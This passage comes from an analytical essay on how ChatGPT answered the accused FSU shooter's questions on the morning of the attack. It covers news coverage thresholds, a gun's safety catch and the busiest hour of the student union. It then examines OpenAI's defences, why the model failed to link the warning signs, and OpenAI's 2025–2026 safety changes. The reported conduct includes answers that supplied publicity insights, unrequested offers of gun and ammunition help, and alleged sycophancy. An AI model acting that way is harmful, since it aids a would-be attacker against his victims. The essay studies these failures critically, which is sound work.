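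It also comes close to the "strategic insights" that could add to the danger, which OpenAI's rule on dual-use information required the model to leave out. That rule applies whatever the user intends. OpenAI could reply that none of the rule's examples concerns publicity, and that researchers and journalists write openly about the same thing. Even so, the answers about coverage seem to be the most likely breach of the rules in the published record, and a more serious one than the better-known answer about the safety catch.

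When he followed up with "what about 3 plus at fsu", ChatGPT's reply cited a November 2014 shooting in which a gunman shot three people at the university's Strozier Library. That history makes an innocent reading more plausible, since students on the campus have reason to wonder about such things. So does his question just beforehand, reported by WKMG, about why the most recent school shooting had not been on television. A student irritated by the news coverage might have asked a similar follow-up. Yet a frightened student has little reason to check whether an attack on his own campus would have enough victims to make the news. Nobody reading the message could have known that he was planning an attack, but a careful reader would have started to wonder whether he was.

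Brown doubts that there was much to notice, because the user may have asked about guns, crowds and past shootings at different times. The Phoenix's story in Orlando Weekly largely answers this doubt. It places all three subjects in one morning, with the questions about guns and the student union within about two hours of each other. The timing doesn't show how much of the earlier messages the model still had access to.

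The answer about the student union was exact, but it probably taught him little, since he studied at FSU and students know when their union is busy. ChatGPT also volunteered that Friday evenings are lively, a detail that the state's *Complaint* singles out, though the attack took place on a Thursday.

The state's account of the guns is unreliable. The state says that minutes before the attack, ChatGPT explained how to operate the Glock that killed both men. But in the log the Phoenix obtained, the question at 11:54 was about the shotgun, which failed to fire. The state also puts the question about the country's reaction after the questions about victims and the student union, whereas WKMG puts it before them. The order matters because a general question looks more innocent before anyone has mentioned a number of victims.

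Mall alleges that ChatGPT also discussed how deadly a shotgun is at close range and how often head wounds kill. She gives no date, and she makes the allegation on "information and belief", which means she cannot vouch for it personally. A hunter might ask about range, and a novelist or medical student might ask about head wounds, though questions about head wounds have fewer everyday uses. The user had brought up suicide for a year, so he might have been asking about killing himself, and in that case OpenAI's rules called for ChatGPT to express concern and suggest a crisis line. If the exchange went as Mall describes, it is harder to defend than anything reporters have quoted about safety catches.

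### The offer to recommend a gun

The Phoenix quotes an answer from ChatGPT about whether a type of ammunition was safe in the shotgun, followed directly by an offer to recommend a gun or ammunition if he said what he planned to use it for. On its own, the offer is what a shop assistant would say, because hunters and target shooters need different guns and ammunition, and a customer who asks about an unsafe combination may have misunderstood something basic.

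Judging by the published record, the offer gave him no practical help. He already had access to both guns, and reporters have quoted neither a reply from him nor a recommendation from ChatGPT. Uthmeier's statement, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that ChatGPT advised him "on what type of gun to use" is therefore stronger than the published quotes support, though prosecutors have the whole log.

The offer is troubling because ChatGPT asked what he wanted the gun for only to give him better service, when his purpose was the one fact that separated a lawful enquiry from a criminal one. A truthful answer would have required ChatGPT to refuse under its rules, while saying he was going target shooting would have got him a more tailored answer. He apparently didn't state a purpose, and the conversation went on, whereas a shop assistant who had heard the same customer ask about victims at FSU would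 have waited for a reply.

Mall's suit describes a second instance of unrequested help. After warning the accused that the ammunition could damage the gun and injure him, ChatGPT allegedly mentioned a specialist product that might get round the problem. This fits the definition of planning help better than the offer does, because it suggested a way past an obstacle he had met. Nothing in the public record suggests that he bought or used the product.

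### OpenAI's argument, premise by premise

OpenAI's public defence has hardly changed since April. In May, another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, repeated it almost word for word in an Associated Press story that PBS carried. He said ChatGPT gave factual answers, the information was widely available in public sources, and the chatbot did not encourage or promote anything illegal or harmful. The company concludes that ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime.

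Most of the answers were factual, as claimed, and WCTV also wrote that ChatGPT "appears to give factual responses". The exceptions are its answers about news coverage. Its rule of thumb about what the press will notice is a generalisation, and its statement that a shooting at FSU would almost certainly make the national news is a forecast. Both were reasonable, but ChatGPT composed them for the person who asked.

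The claim about public sources is also mostly true, and obviously so for the guns, since manufacturers publish manuals. It is more accurate for the individual facts than for the finished answers.

The quoted answers from the last morning support the company's claim that ChatGPT did not encourage illegal behaviour. But OpenAI's own rule prohibits the model from facilitating illegal behaviour as well as encouraging it, and the company's statement denies only the encouragement. An accomplice can facilitate a crime without encouraging it, for example by handing over a map.

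A factual answer may also encourage someone even if its wording is neutral. Mother Jones (2026), a magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, interviewed five threat assessors, specialists who judge whether a person is likely to become violent and how to prevent it. One of them, who has psychiatric expertise, said that getting technical details from a chatbot gives insecure people "a feeling of power" that reinforces their plans. The expert was describing about half a dozen confidential cases, which outsiders cannot check, rather than the FSU logs. If the expert is right, no one can tell from a transcript alone whether an answer encouraged the person who read it.

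Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion also depends on the premise that a factual, public and neutral answer can never be wrongful help. OpenAI's own rules contradict that premise, because they bar ChatGPT from giving even the volume of a sphere to a user who says he wants to build a bomb.

OpenAI makes a better argument in court than in its press statements, because there it addresses the user's purpose. In asking a federal judge to dismiss one of the lawsuits, it says that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement to the Phoenix, printed in Orlando Weekly, that it builds ChatGPT to recognise what people intend and to answer them safely. After claiming this publicly, OpenAI cannot defend ChatGPT as though it were an encyclopaedia. It can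 still argue that the intent was too well hidden, and it would be right about most of the questions taken one at a time.

### What a chatbot adds to public facts

Elsewhere in its rules, OpenAI bars the model from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if someone has already put it online. In one sample, a user asks for the home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details of a company's employees. OpenAI says the model should refuse, even if the numbers have leaked. The model may share a mayor's office phone number but not her personal mobile number.

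A different rule relies on the opposite reasoning. The model may translate, summarise or reformat some sensitive material that a user pastes in, because the user already has it and the added risk is small. But it may not fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details. Together, the two rules imply that availability reduces the risk of an answer without removing it, and that the remaining risk depends on what the model does with the facts.

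A chatbot can gather scattered facts, fit them to the person asking and offer to continue. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that vulnerable people can now produce, in a few minutes, an action plan they could not have put together themselves, a process she calls "facilitated fixation". The term only partly fits the FSU case. Nobody has published an answer in which ChatGPT wrote the accused a plan. He asked short, separate questions and put the information together himself, and ChatGPT gathered much for him only in its answer about coverage.

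The offers to continue are easier to find. At least four of that morning's answers offered more information, on how events would unfold in Florida, coverage of other kinds of institution, guns and ammunition, and a different model of shotgun. The wording is nearly the same each time, so the offers seem to be the product's usual behavior rather than a reaction to this user. They still distinguish a chatbot from a manual, which can't offer to answer further questions. No report shows the user accepting any of these offers.

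Publishers have faced liability for public information before. The law professor John Banzhaf, quoted in The College Fix, compares the FSU case with a suit against the publishers of a book that someone had used as advice for a murder. Their free-speech defence failed even though the book was on open sale. He probably means the litigation over *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, in which the publisher conceded, for the purposes of argument, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, so the precedent shows that public availability is not a complete defence, but it does little to show that OpenAI is liable. Chabba's widow also rejects the free-speech defence in her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

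### Whether refusing would have changed anything

Brown gives the fullest defense of OpenAI, arguing that the accused could have found everything with a basic search and that a determined criminal does not give up because a chatbot declines to answer. Brown adds that training ChatGPT to avoid guns or the history of mass shootings would take information away from people who want it for harmless or useful reasons, including those who study gun violence to prevent it. The facts of the case support much of this. The accused had two guns and knew the campus, and the weapon he asked about last never fired. The published logs do not support Mall's claim that the accused would have been "unable" to carry out the attack without ChatGPT.

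The argument is stronger at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI says that ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones, so a type of question that makes up one in a million of them would arrive more than 2,500 times a day. Nearly everyone who asks how a safety catch works has an ordinary reason, and a refusal could leave some of them handling a loaded gun they don't understand. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, which concerns suits over other chatbots, reports the argument that restricting what a chatbot may produce also restricts people's freedom to receive information.

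Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, compares OpenAI to a carmaker, which nobody blames when a driver commits manslaughter. WUFT's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026) quotes her as saying that responsibility lies with the user who deliberately broke the terms of service. The comparison works better for a general-purpose tool that leaves its maker's control when it is sold than for a service that the company operates throughout the conversation. A taxi driver would be a closer comparison, because he also serves anyone who gets in but may hear something during the ride that should make him stop.

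Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, asked in comments to WUFT how far people want AI tools "monitoring and making guesses" about whether they might be planning crimes. Michael German, a civil-liberties advocate and former FBI agent, shares this worry and told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces many false alarms. But he also thinks a company should be liable if its product can encourage people to do harm. Concern about monitoring is compatible with support for liability, because a model can answer more carefully without anyone reporting the user.

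Brown compares ChatGPT's answers with a refusal, and the claim that nothing would have changed is persuasive against that alternative. Threat assessors have a different alternative in mind. One with decades of casework told Mother Jones in a later article (2026) that young mass shooters in particular are often highly ambivalent about killing others and themselves. The expert said investigators have learned that someone has to ask such a person what is wrong, show care and, at the right moment, urge them to tell somebody about their thoughts.

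The features that make a chatbot more useful to an attacker than a manual also give it a chance to interrupt him, which a web search cannot do. OpenAI's rules allowed ChatGPT to try, because they barred it from asking about intent to decide whether to refuse, but not from asking out of concern. If ChatGPT had responded to "3 plus at fsu" by asking whether the user was all right, the question would at most have briefly annoyed a curious student.

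No one can know whether it would have reached the accused. His question about what happens to school shooters after they are caught might suggest doubt. His long wait in the parking garage could have been hesitation, or he could have been waiting for the lunchtime crowd. The expert also said there was no evidence that chatbots could yet respond adequately to someone in that state.

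## Why ChatGPT did not connect the questions

ChatGPT kept answering the accused's questions on the morning of 17 April 2025, although a friend who had heard them all would probably have asked him what was going on. There are four likely explanations. OpenAI's rules may have allowed each answer. The model may have had the earlier messages but given them too little weight. The warning signs may have been in conversations outside its context. Its training may also have rewarded helpful and agreeable replies. More than one of these may be true, and the best explanation differs from question to question.

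### Intent as an inference

Nobody can observe another person's intent, so a chat model, like a shop assistant or a detective, has to infer it from evidence such as what the person says, when he says it and what he said before.

Intent can also change. WKMG wrote that the question about how the country would react to a shooting at FSU appeared to "set off a plan". If so, there was no plan to detect when the accused asked about Timothy McVeigh in 2024 or about Columbine in March 2025. Those messages were at most signs of risk, and many people who show such signs never hurt anyone. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Chabba's widow describes a more gradual process, in which the accused came to "cement a plan" over months of friendly conversation.

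A single message can reveal intent, as with "I want to shoot someone", the example in OpenAI's rules. In other cases the evidence builds up over one conversation. "What about 3 plus at fsu" means almost nothing by itself, but it is alarming right after a question about how many victims bring news coverage. The evidence may also be spread over several conversations, for example if a user writes about suicide in one, past school shootings in another and a gun in a third. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2026 that a message can seem harmless while a pattern within or across conversations suggests something worse.

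From the log, ChatGPT appears to have done better when one message or a short exchange contained most of the relevant information, as with the request that ended the sexual role-play and the question about the 15-year-old girl.

### How four weak clues add up

Evidence of a planned attack has to overcome a very low base rate, meaning how common something is in the whole population before anyone considers the evidence about one case. Hardly any ChatGPT users are planning a shooting. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a few questions can shift such a small number. Its odds form is:

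odds after a question = odds before the question × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone planning an attack would ask the question, divided by the probability that anyone else would. A ratio of 100 means that people planning an attack are 100 times as likely as other people to ask it. Most people who ask it could still have no such plan, because other people far outnumber those planning an attack.

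The example below is illustrative. Its figures are round guesses that make the arithmetic easy to follow, and they do not come from data.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio (illustrative) | Odds that the user is planning a shooting |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 10,000,000 |
| Asks how the country would react to a shooting at his own university | 100 | 1 to 100,000 |
| Asks how many victims bring news coverage | 20 | 1 to 5,000 |
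| Asks how a gun works | 10 | 1 to 500 |
| Asks when the student union is busiest | 5 | 1 to 100 |

Together the four questions multiply the starting odds by 100,000, which brings them to 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1 per cent. With only the question about the student union, the odds would be 1 to 2 million, and a model would be right to treat the user as a student who wants to avoid the lunch queue.

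Multiplying the ratios assumes that the questions are independent, meaning that people who ask one are no more likely than others to ask the next, both among those planning an attack and among everyone else. This is certainly false. A student who has been reading about school shootings may ask about both the country's reaction and the news coverage, so the second question adds less evidence once he has asked the first. If the second question's ratio falls from 20 to 4, the final odds fall to 1 to 500.

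The error can also be an underestimate. A harmless user might ask the first two questions out of worry about shootings and the third because of a new gun, but few would have both reasons on the same morning. The gun question may therefore deserve a ratio well above 10 when it follows the other two. The correct method is to estimate each ratio given everything the user has already asked. Even OpenAI would struggle to do that, because it has data on so few real attackers.

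Small mistakes in the guesses also multiply. The true odds are 1 to 1,600 if every ratio in the table is twice what it should be, and about 1 to 6 if every ratio is half what it should be. People also chose these four questions from the log after the attack, and anyone who exchanges 13,000 messages with a chatbot will produce a few that look sinister side by side. These four are stronger evidence than that because the accused sent them within a few hours.

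At odds of 1 to 100, there would be about a hundred harmless users for each one who was planning an attack. Those odds are high enough to justify a more careful answer. ChatGPT could ask whether the user is all right, or leave out the list of things that make a killing more newsworthy, and either would inconvenience the harmless users very little. A visit from armed police would be much worse for them, and some of them would be students who had asked because they were afraid of a shooting.

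A 1 per cent chance of a massacre is frighteningly high, but the sensible response is to get more evidence quickly, for instance by having a person read the conversation, before deciding whether to call the police.

ChatGPT's developers can train it to reply more carefully as such evidence accumulates, even though it does not work through this formula before it replies. The published replies from that morning show little sign of increasing care.

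### What the records show about that morning

The amount of evidence the model had depends on which questions were in the same conversation, because messages from other conversations could reach it only through stored notes. According to *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, the accused had hundreds of chats. With 13,000 messages in total, the average is between 13 and 65 messages per chat.

Press reports do not show where one conversation ended and the next began, but three of the questions were almost certainly in the same conversation, because ChatGPT's replies to two of them relied on earlier messages. The accused had just asked about the last school shooting when, in the log that Orlando Weekly quotes, he asked how many victims "it" usually takes to get into the media. ChatGPT correctly answered about a shooting. He then asked "what about 3 plus at fsu", and ChatGPT correctly answered about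 a shooting with three or more victims, which it could not have done without the previous question.

It is less certain that he expressed his despair and asked about the country's reaction in the same conversation. WKMG describes ChatGPT trying to console him "in the conversation" and then gives the question about FSU. WCTV writes that the conversation turned to practical questions after he had expressed suicidal feelings. Both accounts suggest a single chat, but the reporters may have used "conversation" for everything he typed that morning, especially if the chats run one after another in the file they received.

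The published questions about the student union and the shotgun's safety catch don't show whether he asked them in the same conversation or in a new one. Each names the building or the gun, so it makes sense without any earlier message.

The published messages do not identify the model either. It was probably GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default. OpenAI had released it in May 2024, according to *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a suit by Madison Askins, who was among the injured. Other models were available. Joshi's complaint mentions a preview of GPT-4.5, launched in February 2025, and o3 and o4-mini, released the day before the attack. OpenAI also updates models without renaming them, so even "GPT-4o" does not identify the exact version.

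### The rules allowed each answer

If OpenAI's rules explain why ChatGPT did not connect the questions, the model did not malfunction. OpenAI had told it to assume good faith when a user's purpose was unclear. If the model applied that instruction to each message separately, it would have answered the questions about guns and the student union much as it did. OpenAI's argument in court that it could not have known the shooter's plans is easiest to defend if this explanation is right.

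The match between the rules and the answers is weak evidence that the rules produced the answers, because a model with no training on ambiguous requests would also have explained a safety catch. The rules also don't explain the answers about news coverage well, since those answers probably broke the rule against strategic insights.

The rules also did not require the model to treat each message separately. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told the model to lean towards treating earlier context as relevant, and listed the time between messages as one of the cues. The coverage questions came about a minute apart. Although OpenAI wrote that passage for another purpose, a model that had learned it well would have had good reason to read the two questions together.

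OpenAI's training materials could show how much the rules mattered. The company presumably gave more detailed guidance to the people who wrote and rated sample answers. If OpenAI told them to approve neutral answers about firearms even after talk of a shooting, the rules explain much of why ChatGPT did not connect the questions. If it told them to approve a refusal or a message of concern, the model failed to learn what OpenAI meant to teach it.

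### The earlier messages had too little weight

A message can be in the model's context and still have almost no effect on the reply. As the model writes its answer, a mechanism called attention calculates how strongly each earlier piece of text should influence the next one. The model learns this weighting in training. It may become very good at using earlier messages to work out what a question means without learning to use them as evidence of what the user intends.

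This is the best explanation of the reply to "3 plus at fsu". ChatGPT clearly had the earlier question in its context, because it used that question to interpret the new one. But the published reply was no more cautious than a routine answer about the news. Missing information cannot explain that lack of caution, at least for the question about victims.

OpenAI has admitted to a related weakness. In a later statement that Askins quotes, it said its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its example was a user who mentions suicide and at first gets a hotline number, but many messages later gets an answer that violates the safeguards. Whether this affected the accused's conversation that morning depends on its length, which the press has not reported. It may have been short if he had opened a new chat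 after waking up.

In a very long conversation, some messages may not reach the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec*, when a conversation is too long for the model to process in full, ChatGPT shortens it, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which messages remain. This shortening is unlikely to have removed a question from a minute earlier, but it could have removed one from the previous week.

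OpenAI later tested how well its models handle danger that emerges gradually. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes simulated high-risk conversations in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. OpenAI measured how often the model gave the desired safe response before and after a set of updates. In long single conversations, performance improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others.

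These results support the idea that models give earlier messages too little weight. In a single conversation, the warning signs are normally already in the context, so if training improves the replies, the earlier version must have failed to use some of that information. The gain was smaller for harm to others, perhaps because that danger is harder to recognise, or because the older model already did better on those cases and had less room to improve.

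OpenAI's published figures don't include the rate of safe responses before the improvement. If the 16 per cent improvement is relative, the model might have gone from 50 safe responses in a hundred to 58, or from 80 to about 93. OpenAI also designed the tests, chose the cases and decided which responses counted as safe. It ran the tests about a year after the shooting, on later models than the accused is likely to have used.

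The results also don't show how often the updated models treat harmless people as dangerous. OpenAI found that adding notes about earlier warning signs made no meaningful difference to users' preferences in everyday chats. But everyday chats are easier to judge than those of harmless people whose messages resemble an attacker's, such as a depressed hunter, or a student who fears a shooting and has just inherited a gun. A model could do well on both of OpenAI's measures and still treat many of these people badly.

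### The warning signs were in other conversations

Much of what looks ominous in the full log came months before the attack. Joshi alleges that the accused asked whether a suicide would make the news in Tallahassee, and then what would happen if the dead person was an FSU student. His later questions about coverage closely followed the same pattern, moving from shootings in general to a shooting at FSU. She also says that in the month before the attack he and ChatGPT discussed the 2014 shooting at FSU and one at a Christian school in Nashville. A person reading these messages alongside those from the morning of the attack would see an interest in violent death, publicity and his own university.

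The model probably did not process the questions together. ChatGPT did have a memory feature, which produced its stored notes. Florida's civil complaint dates the feature to 2024 and says it was on by default, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Askins adds that users could turn it off. The feature seems to have been working for the accused, because Joshi alleges that, days before the shooting, ChatGPT recalled that he had recently become a Christian, though he may have mentioned his conversion earlier in the same chat.

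OpenAI built ChatGPT's memory feature to personalise answers, and a note that a user is Christian helps with that. Notes that he had asked about Columbine, or whether a suicide would make the news, are less obviously useful. In the published log, important facts, such as the age of the girl he had met online, also appear not to have carried over between conversations.

The lawsuits tend not to distinguish between what was stored in the account and what was in the model's context. Askins writes that by the last morning ChatGPT "had information" about his loneliness, his interest in extremism and the guns he had photographed. That information was on OpenAI's servers, but the model could use only what the software placed in its context for each reply. The distinction matters more for working out what went wrong than for judging OpenAI, which chose what the software would carry over.

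OpenAI's own account fits this explanation well. In its May 2026 article on context, it wrote that a later conversation "may appear benign" without notes on earlier danger signs. By then it had introduced safety summaries to supply such notes. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, gave the safe response 52 per cent more often in cases of harm to others and 39 per cent more often in cases of suicide and self-harm. The gain was greater for harm to others, the reverse of the result within single conversations. Missing context may have been a larger part of the problem when other people were in danger, but this is only a guess without the starting rates.

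Joshi and Askins both argue that OpenAI could have built cumulative detection of this kind before the attack. The company says its 2026 changes drew on more than two years of collaboration with mental health and safety experts, so it was working on related problems by the spring of 2024. That does not prove it had a usable system a year later.

To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to produce the notes stored for the account on 17 April, a record of which conversation each message belonged to, and the full context the software gave the model for each reply. If the gun questions were in a new chat and the notes contained only his religion and his exercise routine, the model had almost no evidence of danger when it answered them. If all the questions were in one chat, missing context explains very little about the model's replies on the last morning.

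### Training rewarded help and agreement

Askins argues that the people whose ratings help train chat models tend to score affirming replies higher than critical ones, which encourages sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. She also cites Stanford research that found people trusted and preferred sycophantic replies. If so, developers have a commercial reason to keep their models sycophantic.

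The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 seems to have been released after the shooting on 17 April, too late to explain these answers. OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawal referred to "last week's" update. According to Joshi, the withdrawal came within days of the release, and Askins dates a further statement to 2 May. However, Joshi alleges that OpenAI had received internal warnings about sycophancy in GPT-4o in 2024, so a milder form of the tendency may already have been present.

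Sycophancy is a poor explanation of ChatGPT's answers on the last morning. The accused was mostly asking for facts and gave it few opinions to agree with, and sycophancy would not make a model more likely to explain a safety catch. It better explains the months before, when, as Joshi alleges, ChatGPT praised him and responded to an account of his mental health with flattering support. That could have made him more attached to the chatbot, or bolder.

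Training for helpfulness explains more. Joshi alleges that OpenAI built a system that stayed in the conversation, accepted the user's framing and asked follow-up questions to keep him engaged. The repeated offers of more information fit that description, but they would also make sense if OpenAI had simply found that users like assistants that anticipate the next question.

User feedback could have made this worse. A person who clicks a thumbs-up is usually reacting to a single reply, and a direct answer looks better than a worried question when nothing in that exchange seems wrong. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". Training with the same omission would do little to make a model more careful over the course of a morning. But this is an inference from a different version's failure. Only OpenAI's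 records could show whether people had marked down replies that expressed concern, and whether its tests before release included any conversation like this one.

### Running the conversation again

OpenAI could test the explanations against one another if it has kept the version of the model that answered. It would give that version the same context it had on 17 April and collect many replies, since a chat model can answer the same message differently each time. This would show whether the published answers were typical. If the model usually expressed concern and the accused happened to receive unusual replies, none of the four explanations would be quite right.

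The company could then put all of the morning's questions into one conversation. If the replies became much more cautious, the use of separate chats was probably the cause. It could also add short notes about the earlier messages on suicide and school shootings. If the model still explained the safety catch with all of this in its context, the problem would be in its rules or training.

To tell those two explanations apart, OpenAI could ask the same model, in a separate run, whether the user might be planning violence. If the model answered yes, even though it had answered his questions in the original conversation, it could recognise the danger but had not learned to act on it. If it answered no, it had failed to recognise the pattern. The result would need careful interpretation, because the question prompts the model to look for a danger that nothing in the original conversation named.

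Outsiders cannot properly rerun the conversation to test why ChatGPT did not connect the questions. Reporters and prosecutors have the messages, but a fair test also requires the exact model and the context that the software assembled for each reply. In the requests it published in April 2026, Florida did not ask OpenAI to rerun the conversation.

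## How ChatGPT was changed to use earlier context

Since the shooting, OpenAI has made two main changes to how ChatGPT handles dangerous questions. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, it began training models to respond based on how dangerous an answer would be, rather than mostly on how suspicious the request looked. In May 2026, it announced that it had also trained ChatGPT to detect warning signs that build up over a conversation, and had introduced notes that record these signs for use in later conversations. The 2025 change works best on information that is dangerous in itself, but the accused asked for little of that, so the 2026 change is more relevant to his case.

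### Judging the answer as well as the request

Before GPT-5, OpenAI's safety training taught models to judge from a request whether the user seemed to mean harm, then either answer in full or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that the wording of a request could decide the outcome even when the information was equally dangerous. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, both asking for the same technical figures. o3 supplied everything when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused the blunter version in a single sentence.

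Safe completion gives the model more choices. The model should answer harmless requests fully. When the subject is restricted but not forbidden, it should give general guidance without operational detail. When it cannot safely answer any part of a request, it should decline politely, briefly say why and suggest something safer.

OpenAI trains this behaviour in two stages. The model first learns from sample replies that another model wrote while consulting the safety policy. It then writes replies of its own and receives a score for each one:

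reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for a dangerous procedure. In this invented example, a complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A one-line refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the procedure might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. A reply can also count as helpful without doing what the user asked if it serves the person's wellbeing or points to a good alternative, which matters when the user is in distress.

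OpenAI rewrote its internal policy on illegal activity to match. The model is now supposed to judge whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas can all do. It may give general information, such as a broad description of car thieves' methods. The user's intent still matters only if they say they want to do harm. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

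Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. Those models differ in many other ways, so better evidence for the method comes from a smaller experiment in which only the safety training differed. In that experiment, safety improved on the unclear prompts and stayed about the same on the rest. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 per cent of the new model's replies safe, against 87 per cent for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other model's in 30 per cent. The method's clearest benefit was therefore more helpful replies at about the same level of safety.

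Safe completion would have changed only some of the answers to the FSU questions. A list of what makes a killing more newsworthy could count as supplying ideas, and suggesting a product to get round an ammunition problem, as ChatGPT allegedly did, looks like troubleshooting. But an explanation of a safety catch scores well on both factors, so the formula rewards a full answer unless the grader counts the earlier messages as a danger. OpenAI's point about public information is also stronger under this policy, because repeating a fact found in gun manuals hardly lowers a barrier. For such questions, the user's intention is almost the only thing left to judge, and OpenAI had adopted safe completion partly to depend less on intention.

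### The update of May 2026

On 14 May 2026, about three weeks after Florida opened its criminal investigation, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT handles conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The announcement did not mention any specific case.

OpenAI revised its policies with advice from mental health experts and trained ChatGPT to recognise danger from the surrounding messages in a single conversation, even when the latest request looks ordinary. The model should then try to calm the situation, withhold harmful details and guide the user towards support. The October 2025 Model Spec had illustrated this kind of inference only for danger to the user, with the example of the man who asks where to buy a rope. The new training extends it to danger to other people.

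For separate conversations, OpenAI introduced safety summaries. They work roughly as follows:

1. A conversation contains signs of serious danger.
2. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about them.
3. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time.
4. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern to which the note is relevant, ChatGPT can use it and answer more cautiously.

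Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a summary, how much earlier conversation to consider and how long that context should affect ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI did not publish the resulting rules, but it said the summaries are not for personalising answers or for long-term memory, unlike the memory feature ChatGPT already had in 2025.

A user whose conversations each look harmless may never trigger a summary. A summary about suicide may not seem relevant when the same person later asks about a crowded building. OpenAI did not say how soon a summary becomes available, which matters if someone opens a new chat an hour after an alarming one. It also mentioned no way for users to read or correct their summaries.

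### OpenAI's figures

For cases of harm to others, OpenAI reported gains of 16 per cent within long single conversations and 52 per cent across conversations. It did not give the starting rates or say whether the gains were relative or in percentage points.

No model can respond safely more than 100 per cent of the time, which limits how high the earlier rates could have been. In the cross-conversation cases, the earlier rate of safe responses was at most 66 per cent if the 52 per cent gain is relative, or 48 per cent if it is in percentage points. ChatGPT had therefore been failing at least a third of those cases. In single conversations, it had been failing at least 14 per cent of cases before the update. The gains alone don't establish the rates after the update. For example, a relative gain of 52 per cent could have raised the rate of safe responses to 50 per cent or to 99 per cent.

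OpenAI also graded the summaries. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the spread of scores or explain what a 4 means. It could mean that about two-thirds of the summaries had a minor fault (if all scored 4 or 5) or that about one in six was badly wrong (if all scored 1 or 5). The truth is probably closer to the first case. An error could do real harm, since a summary that confuses a novelist's character with the novelist would make ChatGPT suspicious of an innocent person for as long as OpenAI kept it.

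None of these results shows how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method that could help. OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow it, has a new model rewrite the last reply, and grades the result automatically. Using this method, it estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. OpenAI warns that the grading may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and planned attacks are much rarer than harassment. Still, even a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT withholds ordinary information because of earlier messages would be more useful than another percentage from simulated attackers. OpenAI published no such estimate with the May update.

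### The FSU morning under the new design

OpenAI's description of the update supports a reasonable guess at how ChatGPT should have responded if the accused had sent the same messages after the change, though an actual model might have done worse.

Any summary of his 2024 questions about suicide and Timothy McVeigh would probably have expired by April 2025. His March questions about Columbine and Virginia Tech read like a student's questions about history, so they might not have led to a summary. The most likely source of one is the message from the night before, when he wrote that God had given up on him. That summary would have covered the risk of suicide and included nothing about other people.

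The first message that needed extra care was the user's question about how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, because he had already asked what the point of life was. A safer reply would have addressed his despair first. ChatGPT could have asked what had happened and whether he was thinking of hurting himself or anyone else, and said only briefly that a shooting would devastate the campus.

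At 9:27 he asked how many victims it takes to get into the news. Safe completion alone should have kept the threshold and the list of circumstances out of the answer, whoever was asking. ChatGPT could have said that coverage varies and asked why he wanted to know.

The message "What about 3 plus at fsu" should have been the clearest trigger. By then one conversation contained a number of victims, a named place, an interest in publicity and, very probably, his despair. A good reply would have declined to predict the coverage, told him plainly that the question was worrying and asked whether he was thinking of hurting people. It would also have given him a crisis line and urged him to talk to someone he trusted straight away. *ALTSTEER* (2026), an academic paper on steering models towards safer replies, takes a similar approach, in which the model still refuses but adds an explanation and a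 constructive alternative.

After that message, ChatGPT should not have answered his later questions about when the student union was busiest, how to work the guns or which ammunition fitted. It could have suggested locking up the guns or giving them to somebody else for now. To protect a harmless owner with a loaded gun, it could still have given general safety advice, such as pointing the gun in a safe direction, keeping fingers off the trigger and getting help from someone experienced.

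All of this is easier if he stayed in one conversation. If he opened a new chat to ask about guns, ChatGPT would have needed a summary of the exchange about victims within about two hours, and his last question came at 11:54. A system that writes its summaries overnight would have missed everything he wrote that morning. He might also have lied when ChatGPT asked about his intentions, and OpenAI has not explained how the model should weigh a reassuring reply against his earlier messages.

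### Tests by people posing as attackers

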